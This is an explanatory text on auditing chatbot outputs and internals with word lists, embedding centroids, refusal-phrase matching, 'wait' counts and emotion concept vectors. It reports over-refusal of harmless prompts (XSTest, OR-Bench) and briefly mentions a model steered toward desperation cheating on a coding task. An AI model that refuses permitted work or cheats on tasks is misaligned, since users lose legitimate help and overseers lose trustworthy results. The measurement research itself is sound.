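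Averaging word vectors narrows the cone they occupy, since it cancels what is particular to each word and keeps what they share. Suppose two random words have an average cosine of 0.30. If the words in a text are otherwise unrelated, two random ten-word texts will have a cosine of about 0.81, and two fifty-word texts about 0.96. If a chatbot starts writing longer replies, their embeddings could therefore move closer to both a politeness centroid and a rudeness centroid.

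Ethayarajh found that word vectors occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer of the three models. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 in the last.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 38 sentence-embedding models. Nearly all the models scale their vectors to length 1, so an average vector with a length near 0 would mean the embeddings had almost no shared offset. The lengths ranged from 0.19 to 0.86. Squaring them gives the expected cosine between two random sentences, about 0.04 for the lowest model and 0.74 for the highest. The researchers deliberately included models with a large offset, so the typical model may have a smaller one than this sample suggests.

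Models that haven't been tuned for comparing sentences usually give unrelated sentences higher cosines than tuned models do. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports average cosines between random sentences of 0.78 to 0.98 for four Turkish encoders. BERTurk, the general Turkish model in the study of Ottoman court records, has the lowest average.

A few dimensions with much higher variance than the rest can also dominate the cosine. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders on seven data sets of sentence pairs with known similarity. Nine encoders were "crowded", meaning that one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. In GPT-2, a single dimension held 41%. Cosine's rank correlation with the known similarities averaged 0.32 on the crowded encoders and 0.60 on the other ten.

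Most of the crowded encoders were plain language models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and most of the uncrowded ones had been trained to compare sentences. Both groups had exceptions, so an auditor should test an encoder for crowding rather than infer it from the training. The two problems can also occur separately. BGE-base has no dominant dimension in Parupudi's test, but Ren and colleagues found that the average vector in version 1.5 of the model has length 0.59, which implies an average cosine of about 0.35 between random sentences.

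### Topic and style

An auditor of a customer-service chatbot will probably take examples of politeness from customer-service conversations. Those examples will also have topics in common, namely refunds, orders and deliveries, so their centroid will represent these topics as well as politeness.

Suppose the first coordinate is politeness and the second is customer-service talk, and the polite examples average (2, 4). The last two columns of the table replace the centroid with an axis, using rude examples from two different places.

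| Reply | Vector | Centroid | Axis, rude examples from customer service | Axis, rude examples from social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You typed the wrong order number again." | (−1, 5) | 0.79 | −1 | 2.8 |
| "Could you please say which equation you mean?" | (4, 0) | 0.45 | 4 | 2.8 |

The centroid ranks the curt reply about an order well above the courteous one about an equation, so it detects customer service better than politeness. Subtracting the average of rude customer-service examples, (−2, 4), removes the topic from the axis and ranks the courteous reply higher, while subtracting the average of rude social-media examples, (−2, 0), leaves the topic in and the two replies tie.

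In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) estimated a direction in a word embedding for each of the Big Five personality traits, using 60 questionnaire items and how strongly each item reflects the trait. The words nearest the conscientious end included "high-quality", "robust" and "sturdy", which describe products better than people, so a chatbot that recommends sturdy boots would score as conscientious. One end of the openness direction consisted of words about politics and legislation, because the questionnaire treats liberalism as part of openness.

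The same method did better with more varied examples. It arranged 27 emotions from unpleasant to pleasant much as theory predicts, using about 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled for those emotions. Sixty short items are probably too few to separate a trait from the subjects the items happen to mention, and an auditor with a few dozen polite replies faces a similar problem.

A direct check is to score replies whose politeness and topic don't go together, such as curt refund notices and courteous answers about algebra. If the refund notices score higher, the centroid is measuring the topic.

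### Do readers notice the same associations?

Human coding can show whether a centroid scores single replies correctly. Measures such as WEAT are harder to check because they give one score to a whole collection, and nobody can read hundreds of thousands of articles and report the overall impression. In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) used an experiment to get around this problem.

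They started from an earlier study of 697,913 German news articles, which had measured whether ethnic groups were associated with words for fear or admiration. They chose Italians, whom the news had portrayed in a balanced way, and collected pairs of sentences that indirectly link Italians to admiration. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor, while another, from elsewhere, praises an actor's admirable performance. They made a fear package and a control package in the same way.

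To check that the embedding detected these links, the team removed every mention of Italians from the articles, added one package and retrained the embedding 100 times. The median scores were in the expected order, with the control package between the other two.

Then 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one package and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Readers of the fear package saw a more negative and more frightening portrayal than other readers did, and readers of the admiration package saw a more admiring one. Which package people read explained 16% to 21% of the variation in ratings, a large effect for such an experiment. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration package did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control package did.

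This is good evidence that an embedding can detect associations that readers also notice, but the researchers made the test fairly easy. They used the same embedding to find sentences near the two extremes, then edited them by hand. The emotional packages also contained explicit words such as "admirable", so readers may have responded partly to the general mood rather than the indirect link. With only three packages, the experiment can't show whether readers would notice the difference behind a small gap in scores, which we would need to know to compare two chatbots.

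### Centring, removing directions and choosing opposites

Centring means subtracting the average vector from every vector, as in the last column of the offset example. It reliably removes the part the vectors share. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centroids of a language model's activations had an average cosine of 0.362 with each other before centring and 0.002 after. *The False Resonance* (2026) also centres its embeddings of emotional speech, because random pairs of recordings scored between 0.92 and 0.98 without it.

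Centring usually improves accuracy only slightly. Ren and colleagues removed the shared direction from each embedding and found that classification clearly improved for 29 of 38 models and clearly worsened for none. But for the five models they studied most closely, the average change across tasks was between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. Such small changes make sense if the offset takes up about the same share of every sentence's vector in these models, because it then shifts all the cosines without changing their order much. Centring therefore matters more to an auditor who wants to interpret a cosine of 0.80 than to one who only ranks replies.

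The score depends on which average vector the auditor subtracts from the embeddings. If an auditor centres the old and new chatbots' replies separately, both versions end up with the same average vector, and any overall difference in politeness disappears. Subtracting the same average from both versions avoids this. An average from the audited replies also removes whatever topic they all share, while one from Wikipedia removes only the offset common to embeddings in general.

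Removing dominant directions is a stronger treatment that helps some encoders and harms others. When Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance, the average correlation on crowded encoders rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect. On the other encoders, accuracy fell by 0.014 because their leading directions carried useful information. When Ren and colleagues applied whitening, which scales all directions to equal variance, accuracy fell on every model, by up to 5.2 points.

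Estimating the dominant directions from the audited replies is especially risky. If those replies differ mainly in politeness, the first direction may be politeness, and removing it could remove politeness from the scores. Removal also doesn't eliminate topic leakage, since Plisiecki had already removed the top direction when "sturdy" appeared under conscientiousness.

An axis built from opposed examples cancels both the offset and the topic, provided both sides cover the same topics. The surest way to match topics is to have writers produce a polite and a rude version of each reply. The two versions should also match in length and formality as far as possible, because polite versions tend to be longer and the axis will otherwise reflect length too.

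Anyone who uses an axis still assumes that more of one concept means less of the other. Müller and colleagues question this for fear and admiration, since the admiring sentences did not reduce fear. Politeness and rudeness may not be perfect opposites either. "Thank you for your patience, but a child could have followed these instructions" is both polite and rude, and an axis could place it in the middle, next to a neutral reply such as "Your refund will arrive on Friday." Scoring each reply separately against a polite centroid and a rude centroid, after centring, could distinguish the two replies.

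## How well do these measures work on text written by language models?

Researchers built and tested most word lists and centroids on text written by people. Chatbot replies are a different kind of text, so a measure can lose accuracy on them, as the Stanford politeness classifiers did when moved between Wikipedia and Stack Exchange.

Chatbots rely on stock phrases more than human writers do, and these phrases differ by model. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests, notes that GPT-3.5's refusals often open with "I'm sorry, but" and Claude's with "I apologize". A politeness list that contains "sorry" but not "apologize" would rate GPT-3.5's refusals as more polite, even though both phrases are apologies.

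Chatbots also repeat what users write. If a reply to a customer begins "I understand that you're furious", an anger list counts the customer's emotion as the chatbot's. Dividing by length also makes a single "thanks" count for very little in a long answer.

Model text can be more uniform than human text. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, language models imitating particular people wrote texts that varied less in length than those people's own, probably partly because the prompts set a target length. If chatbot replies are also more uniform in politeness, a politeness score has smaller differences to detect. Suppose a score correlates at 0.60 with readers' ratings of human emails. If chatbot replies vary half as much in politeness and the score's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.35.

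Finally, training can change a chatbot's wording without changing its conduct. For example, a company could train it to offer help more warmly without making it more useful. Suppose an auditor measures helpfulness with the words "happy", "help" and "assist", whose centroid is (4, 1). A user asks how to reset a router, and two replies have the invented text vectors (3, 2) and (1, 4).

| Reply | Solves the problem? | Word list | Centroid |
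|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help, but I can't assist with that request." | No | 3/11 = 0.27 | 0.94 |
| "Hold the reset button for ten seconds." | Yes | 0 | 0.47 |

Both measures rank the refusal first because they respond to offers of help. Reversing the value of a word after "can't" would lower the refusal's word-list score to 1/11, or 0.09, still above the useful answer's score. Adding words to the list wouldn't solve this, because whether the second reply helps depends on the router.

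### Audits of values, emotions and narratives

*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl, 2023) was an early attempt to audit a chatbot with a word list. The researchers asked the then-current ChatGPT to elaborate on short texts about values such as security and tradition, then counted how often its responses used words from a list of 1,068 value words in ten categories. When the prompts were questionnaire items, the intended category had the highest count for every value. On average, about 42% of the matched words belonged to the intended category, compared with 10% if matches were spread evenly. The researchers found little evidence of value bias.

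The researchers sensibly removed opening sentences such as "As an AI language model", but other stock phrases may have remained. The most common match for the questionnaire prompts was "lead", which is on the list as a power word, and ChatGPT presumably often used it in phrases like "this can lead to". Some matches may also have simply repeated the prompt, since "security" and "power" were among the most frequent matches when the prompt was just the name of a value. The study shows that ChatGPT stayed on the subject it was given, which is weak evidence about the values it would favour when giving advice.

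Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, scored single words, which avoids errors from negation and word order. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotions, hid the emotion words and asked 14 models to fill them in. They then used the NRC list to convert each word into ten yes-or-no values, for eight emotions plus positive and negative sentiment. Without examples in the prompt, the best model, GPT-4o, matched all ten values for 38.8% of the hidden words.

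Three emotion experts also read 213 of the mismatched posts, in which GPT-4o's word and the author's word had different NRC values, without knowing which word was whose. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts, preferred the author's for 89, and found both equally good for 5. The other 22 posts had no majority. The experts often disagreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A mismatch on the NRC list is therefore poor evidence that a model has misread an emotion.

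The list can also hide a real difference. Models often wrote "angry" where the author had written "furious", but the two words have identical NRC values, so the error doesn't lower the score. The models also overused "anxious", "grateful" and "overwhelmed", while people preferred plainer words such as "happy", "scared" and "sad". A list built from people's writing could therefore miss some of the emotion in a model's text.

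In the study of digital twins, researchers had four models write about the COVID-19 pandemic in English while imitating survey participants, then measured each text's cosine similarity to centroids for nostalgia, agency, communion, social ties and threat. On all five constructs, every model's scores were closer to the human ones when it had detailed information about a person than when it had only demographic information, though the gap from human scores remained statistically significant.

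A change in style could explain the improvement, since centroids can pick up style as well as content. The evidence is somewhat against this, because the extra information didn't bring three of the four models' grammar any closer to that of the human texts. But nobody rated the narratives for nostalgia or threat, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the improvement.

The researchers repeated the exercise in Chinese with reviews of a documentary and five different constructs. Detailed information moved one model's scores further from the human scores on all five. Another model's scores no longer differed significantly from the human scores on any of them, but with only 42 participants, the test could easily have missed a difference.

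### Swear words and human ratings

Few studies compare a word count with people's ratings of the same model outputs. Choi and Weber (2026) did so in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They steered Llama-3-70B towards joy or anger, either directly or by way of a neutral state, and had it write 20 sentences in each of the four conditions. Three people who didn't know the conditions rated each sentence's tone and coherence from 1 to 10. A program calculated the share of recognisable English words that were on a profanity list.

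| Steering | Tone (10 = very positive) | Coherence | Profanity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 | 0 |
| Joy, via neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 0 |
| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| Anger, via neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 0.43 |

The profanity count and the raters both separated anger from joy, but this was an easy test. Only about half of the words in the angry outputs were recognisable, and about two in five of those were swear words, so the raters had little else to judge.

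The averages can't show whether angry sentences with more swearing got lower ratings, and those ratings were so close to the minimum of 1 that they had little room to vary. In the joy conditions, people rated the directly steered sentences as more positive, although the difference is only borderline significant. The swear-word count was 0 for both conditions and would presumably be 0 for neutral sentences too. The more serious problem for a customer-service audit is that the count misses a chatbot that is cold or condescending without swearing.

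### Refusals detected by stock phrases

Refusal seems easier to measure because models often refuse in set phrases. Many researchers count a reply as a refusal if it contains or starts with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with hand labels. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones. The annotators distinguished full refusals from partial ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

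| Model | Safe: full | Safe: full or partial | Safe: phrases | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: full or partial | Unsafe: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 38 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2, no safety prompt | 14 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 97.5 | 100 | 95.5 |
| Mistral, safety prompt | 9.6 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 87.5 | 96.5 | 67 |
| Mistral, no safety prompt | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 23.5 | 36 | 7.5 |
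| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96 |

On safe prompts, whether phrase matching overestimates or underestimates the refusal rate depends on the definition of refusal. Compared with the annotators' labels, it overestimates the rate of full refusals for every model. If partial refusals count too, it underestimates the rate for three models and overestimates it only for GPT-4. One of the GPT-4 responses wrongly counted as refusals was a helpful answer about a dead pet that began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

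On unsafe prompts, phrase matching gives too low a refusal rate under either definition. It missed most of Mistral's refusals when the model had no safety prompt, evidently because Mistral used other phrases to refuse.

Phrase matching ranked the models in almost the same order as hand labeling. It also put the effect of Mistral's safety prompt on unsafe requests at 59.5 points, compared with 60.5 by hand. The estimate was close only because phrase matching missed nearly the same number of refusals with and without the prompt. On safe prompts, it understated the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 without a safety prompt, measuring 13.6 points instead of 21.2.

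A measure can also get the total right while mislabeling individual replies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared labels for each reply to the *XSTest* prompts. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies (kappa 0.80), while WildGuard, a model trained to classify refusals, agreed on 96.3% (kappa 0.93). Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies, so phrase matching did reasonably well here, though at the low end of that range.

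*OR-Bench* reports discrepancies of only 2.4% and 1.2% between phrase matching and GPT-4's judgement for two models, and used phrase matching to score its full set of 80,000 prompts. Agreement with GPT-4 is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because GPT-4 can itself disagree with people. In *XSTest*, GPT-4 judged that Llama 2 without a safety prompt had refused 73% of the unsafe prompts, while human annotators found at least a partial refusal for all of them.

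Phrase lists do much worse on a wider range of tasks. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) studied a training set of 4.2 million requests answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human labellers judged that 241 of 450 answers did not deliver what the request asked for. Two published phrase lists found only 4.1% and 5.4% of these, while WildGuard found 94.1%. Across the whole data set, 81% of one list's matches were answers that a language-model judge had labelled compliant all five times, partly because "I cannot" often appears in ordinary answers.

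Recall is low partly because Glass and Miron were looking for any failure to provide what was asked for, including saying that a passage doesn't contain the answer, whereas the lists were made to catch refusals of harmful requests. An auditor measuring evasiveness would have the same problem, since a chatbot can avoid a question without using any refusal phrase.

The position of a refusal phrase in a reply helps to show whether the reply is a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) hand-checked 67 replies that a phrase filter had flagged and found that 63 were refusals, a precision of 0.94. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. All 54 replies that opened with a phrase were refusals, but counting only those would have missed nine refusals.

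All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged reply each, and neither was a refusal, so the overall precision of 0.94 doesn't describe how the filter performed on those two models. The check covered only flagged replies, so it can't show how many refusals the filter missed.

Matching only at the start of a response can also produce false matches. The list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) includes an opening "No.", which can be a valid answer to a yes-or-no question.

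Phrase matching is especially risky when training has changed how a model words its refusals. It easily detects refusals from a model trained to use one fixed sentence, but it may miss those from a model that refuses just as often in varied language. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares models trained in these different ways, and uses GPT-4o to classify their replies so that differences in wording don't decide the result.

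### Counting "wait" in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Researchers often treat "wait" in a trace as a sign that the model is correcting itself. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that "wait" made up about 97.2% of the matches from its list of reflection words, and took this as evidence that the word is reliable. But that figure shows only that the other listed words were rare, not that "wait" marks self-correction.

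*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested what the word "wait" signals. The researchers gave the open model OLMo-3 partly finished maths solutions, with and without a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. The rates below are from before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

| | After an error | After correct steps |
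|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

"Wait" therefore carries information about errors, and more of it after training, but the number of times it appears is a poor estimate of the number of errors. If one step in ten contained an error, only about 24% of the trained model's uses of "wait" would follow an error.

A panel of ten annotators judged 15 of 27 uses of "wait" by OLMo-3 to be reflective at the training stage where the word first became common. In a separate sample of 60 sentences, a rule-based revision detector agreed only weakly with the panel (kappa 0.3).

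Two language models used as judges agreed better with the panel, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.71. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning. By the labels of the judge with a kappa of 0.64, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because that judge labeled too many of the earlier model's sentences as revisions. The sample is small, and the true value behind the panel's 15.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Even so, the reversal shows that a judge can agree moderately well with the panel on single sentences and still get the trend wrong.

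Other studies suggest that keyword counts both include false positives and miss real reflection. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) warns that "wait" and "try again" often give false positives, and that keyword lists miss reflection expressed in other words. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uses of "wait" before the model has settled on an answer from uses afterwards, when it is re-checking. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which draws on 9,841 human annotations, found that double-checks after the answer were mostly shallow and rarely led to a substantive revision. A model could therefore get a high count by repeatedly re-checking a finished answer without correcting anything.

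*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares keyword labels for reasoning steps with labels from three language models used as judges. Even close agreement would only weakly support the keyword labels, because the reversed trend in the OLMo-3 study shows that a judge can get the direction of a change wrong.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) calls its list of backtracking phrases "a surface measure" and uses it only to compare conditions. This is sensible if the conditions don't change the model's vocabulary, but training can change it. Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens and then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

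This result shows that a falling count of "wait" can't be read as worse reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model kept correcting itself silently, because the model may have become more accurate by making fewer mistakes in the first place.

The count also depends on how the auditor runs the model. When the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was set to 1.0, the final OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 76.5 times at 0.6. Counts are even harder to compare between models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) uses a different list of self-correction words for each model and has only summaries of the reasoning for three of the models, so a difference in counts could come from the lists or the summaries.

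The content of a model's comments on its own steps can be more informative than how often it writes "wait". *ReasoningFlow* (2026) labelled each comment that three reasoning models made on an earlier step as positive, uncertain or negative. Steps with a positive comment were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. Counting "wait" would not distinguish "Wait, that's wrong" from "Wait, that does check out".

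## How are word lists and centroids used to read a model's internals?

A model steered towards desperation can cheat on a coding task without expressing desperation in its text, so scoring the text would not reveal the change. An auditor with access to the model's weights can instead apply word lists and centroids to its activations. The centroid becomes a concept vector, and the word list becomes a set of tokens whose scores the auditor reads at an intermediate layer.

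### From centroid to concept vector

To build a politeness vector, an auditor runs polite and rude texts through the model, records the activation **h** at one layer and averages within each set:

**v** = (mean **h** over the polite texts) − (mean **h** over the rude texts)

The score of a new activation is how far it extends along that vector:

score = (**h** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖

This is a semantic axis with activations in place of word embeddings. The auditor also has to choose which layer and tokens to use. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use the last token of the prompt, where the activation should already reflect the kind of reply the model will produce. An average over a whole text instead reflects what the model is reading or writing.

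Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer a theoretical reason why the subtraction could work. They show that, under certain assumptions, an activation is approximately

**h** ≈ **A** **q** + **b**

where **q** lists the log-probability of each concept given the text, **A** is a fixed matrix that mixes them, and **b** is a constant. (One assumption is that the text almost settles which concepts apply.) Subtracting one average from another cancels **b** and leaves **A** times the difference in average **q**. Politeness contributes to that difference, but so does any other concept, such as refunds, that is more probable in one set of texts than in the other.

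### Anthropic's 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues built the emotion vectors for their April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in five steps.

1. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 one-paragraph stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total.
2. They ran the stories through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
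3. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion.
4. They subtracted the mean across all the emotions.
5. They ran emotionally neutral texts through the model and found the main directions in which those activations varied, taking enough of them to explain 50% of the variance. They then removed these directions from every emotion vector.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who tried the method on two small models, write out the removal in the last step. If the neutral directions are **p**₁ to **p**ₖ, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

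**v** − (**v** · **p**₁)**p**₁ − … − (**v** · **p**ₖ)**p**ₖ

For example, removing the direction (0, 1) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (3, 0).

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so most of the subject matter cancels in step 4. Anything else that accompanies an emotion in Claude's stories, such as tears in stories about grief, does not cancel. Step 4 also sets the zero point at the average emotion rather than at neutral text. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) classes 103 of the 171 emotions as negative and 68 as positive, and this imbalance alone could make a neutral text score above zero on "happy".

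Sofroniew and colleagues added step 5 because things unrelated to emotion sometimes influenced the scores. They say the cleaned vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories. They acknowledge that stories may favour stereotyped or explicit expressions of emotion, and that they can't be certain the vectors capture "all or only the emotion concepts we intend".

### Checks on the emotion vectors

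The researchers wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a daughter's first steps (happy) and one about an eviction notice (desperate). They measured the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Each emotion's vector generally scored high on the message written to imply that emotion. The "loving" vector was active on all twelve, which the researchers think reflects the model's tendency to reply with empathy. An auditor who saw a high "loving" score on a single conversation could easily mistake this general tendency for a reaction to that user.

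These messages still contain words associated with the emotion, such as "eviction". So the researchers also changed only a number in a fixed sentence, as in the Tylenol test, where the score for "afraid" rose with the dose. In a related test, the model read "feeling" or "not feeling" followed by an emotion. Both versions had similar scores at the emotion word in early layers, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped almost to zero, a change that an average of static word vectors could not produce.

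Next, they tested whether the vectors were related to the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair from a set of 64, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" was rated 2465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583. Then they computed a score for each emotion vector while the model read each activity. The "blissful" score had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, and the "hostile" score −0.74.

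The correlations show that the vectors carry information related to the model's choices, but not that the model uses the vectors to choose. For example, a word like "defraud" could raise the "hostile" score and separately make the model decline.

#### Whose emotion is it?

A vector's score changes with the speaker and the subject. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one the researchers expected in the reply. Scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with scores at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). Scores in the reply itself correlated more strongly with those at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

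When a text describes one calm person and another with a different emotion, the "calm" score rises again at a later "her" that refers to the calm person. The model can apparently look up a character's emotion when it becomes relevant. But the researchers found no vector that persistently tracked one character's emotional state, including the assistant's, and the classifier they trained to find one failed on natural documents. They suggest that the model may store any such state nonlinearly or recall it from earlier tokens through attention.

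An auditor therefore can't average the "angry" score over a conversation and call the result the chatbot's anger. Scoring only the chatbot's own tokens helps, but as with word lists, an angry letter it drafts for a customer would still raise the average.

Using one set of vectors to compare two versions of a chatbot assumes that each vector kept its meaning through training. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude this way before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Scores rose for "brooding" and "gloomy" and fell for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The researchers report evidence consistent with the assumption but did not rebuild the vectors to check it. Rebuilding them for each version would avoid the assumption, but a difference in scores could then come from differences between the vectors.

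### Reproductions on open models

Anthropic did not release its code, stories or model weights, so other researchers rebuilt the method on models they could download. Hollowell (2026) followed it most closely in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories using the same design and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a model with no assistant training. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

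Most reproductions compare the arrangement of the 171 vectors with human ratings of emotion words. Principal component analysis finds the axes along which the vectors differ most, in order. In Claude, the first axis follows valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and the second follows arousal (calm to excited).

| Study | Model | Stories per emotion | First axis and valence | Second axis and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
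| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 9 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last two rows give the best result over many layers and two sets of stories, which flatters them a little.

Valence appears in every model, but this is weaker evidence about what the models compute than it seems. When Hollowell averaged Gemma's static input embeddings over the same stories, without running any of the model's layers, the first axis still correlated with valence at 0.48. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and treat the arrangement as a sanity check.

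Arousal, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.18 in the static embeddings, so the later layers seem to add it. It is also less stable. In Gemma 2 it matched the second axis only in the later layers and only with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. van der Ben and colleagues found that it depended on which model wrote the stories. With stories by Gemma, both of their models reached correlations above 0.4, but with stories by Apertus neither got much above 0.2. In *Gemotions*, a reproduction on the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the second axis separates stubborn and spiteful emotions from serene ones, which isn't quite arousal.

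The best layer also varies. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. In Apertus, the valence correlation was near zero for the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with one of the two story sets, the correlation peaked in the first half and had almost vanished by layer 18 of 42. Some of this variation could be noise, because nine stories per emotion is very few. In the study of 1,036 pairs of opposites, vectors built from eight stories per side pointed in noticeably different directions. Still, an auditor shouldn't copy a layer from one model to another without testing it.

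#### Single tokens and whole passages

Researchers often illustrate a vector by showing the words on which it is most active. Hollowell checked how reliable this is by scoring 47,274 natural documents (25.1 million tokens). For 52.6% of the vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family scored highest on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for someone's name.

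Hollowell also looked at the 20 highest-scoring documents for each vector, 3,420 in total. The emotion word itself appeared in 148 of them, but the score peaked on that word in only 9.

Whole passages did better than single tokens. Hollowell reports that the top-scoring passages generally fit the emotion, and that every vector scored its own stories at least one standard deviation above ordinary text, with a median of 2.1. The second result is partly circular, since the vectors were derived from those stories. An auditor who wants to flag anger should still average over a passage rather than rely on one high-scoring token.

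Ordinary text doesn't score zero either. In *Gemotions*, "desperate" had the third-highest average score of the 171 emotions on both 5,000 samples of general text and 5,000 samples of chatbot conversations. It is unlikely that most of the text in both collections expresses desperation, so an auditor needs a neutral baseline here too.

### From word list to token scores

A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. These vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix. If **u**ₜ is the row for token t, the token's score is

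zₜ = **u**ₜ · **h**

and its probability is exp(zₜ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same formula to an activation from an earlier layer, so the auditor can see which tokens that activation would promote if the model stopped there.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single score means little on its own. The auditor therefore compares two opposed lists. If A contains tokens that signal compliance and B contains tokens that signal caution, the margin is

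m = (highest z in A) − (highest z in B)

Here are invented scores for a risky request and a harmless version of it.

| Request | "Sure" | "Here" | "Sorry" | "cannot" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmless | 5.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The model would probably comply with both requests, so its replies would look the same. But the margin is 2.1 lower for the risky request, which suggests that the model distinguishes the two requests internally.

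Token lists have some familiar weaknesses. They can't distinguish the two senses of "kind", because both share one row. A longer list has an advantage, because adding tokens can raise its highest score but never lower it. Subtracting the harmless request's margin removes part of this advantage. Many words aren't single tokens, so a list has to leave them out or use fragments such as "desper".

The logit lens can also translate a concept vector into words if **v** replaces **h**. For Claude's "guilty" vector, the five most promoted tokens were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". Hollowell's list for Gemma 2 starts with "guilt" but continues with "carteles", "irée", a rare Korean syllable and "etl". In Llama 3.1 8B, Hong found the emotion's own word among the top 20 tokens for only 57 of 171 vectors, though that is far more than chance would produce with a vocabulary of that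 size.

Whether a token list detects a concept also depends on the layer. In Gemma 2, which has 46 layers, the median emotion word ranked about 23,700th among 256,000 tokens on its own vector at layer 22 and about 5,400th at layer 23. A token list applied to the first half of this model would find almost nothing, although the emotion vectors there already have much of their later arrangement.

#### How many words does an axis need?

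In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built semantic axes directly from token rows so that a robot's face could change expression while a model was still generating text. They used the NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance Lexicon, which contains people's ratings of words on those three scales, with dominance running from controlled to in control. For each scale, they took the most extreme words that are single tokens, averaged the rows for each end, and subtracted one average from the other.

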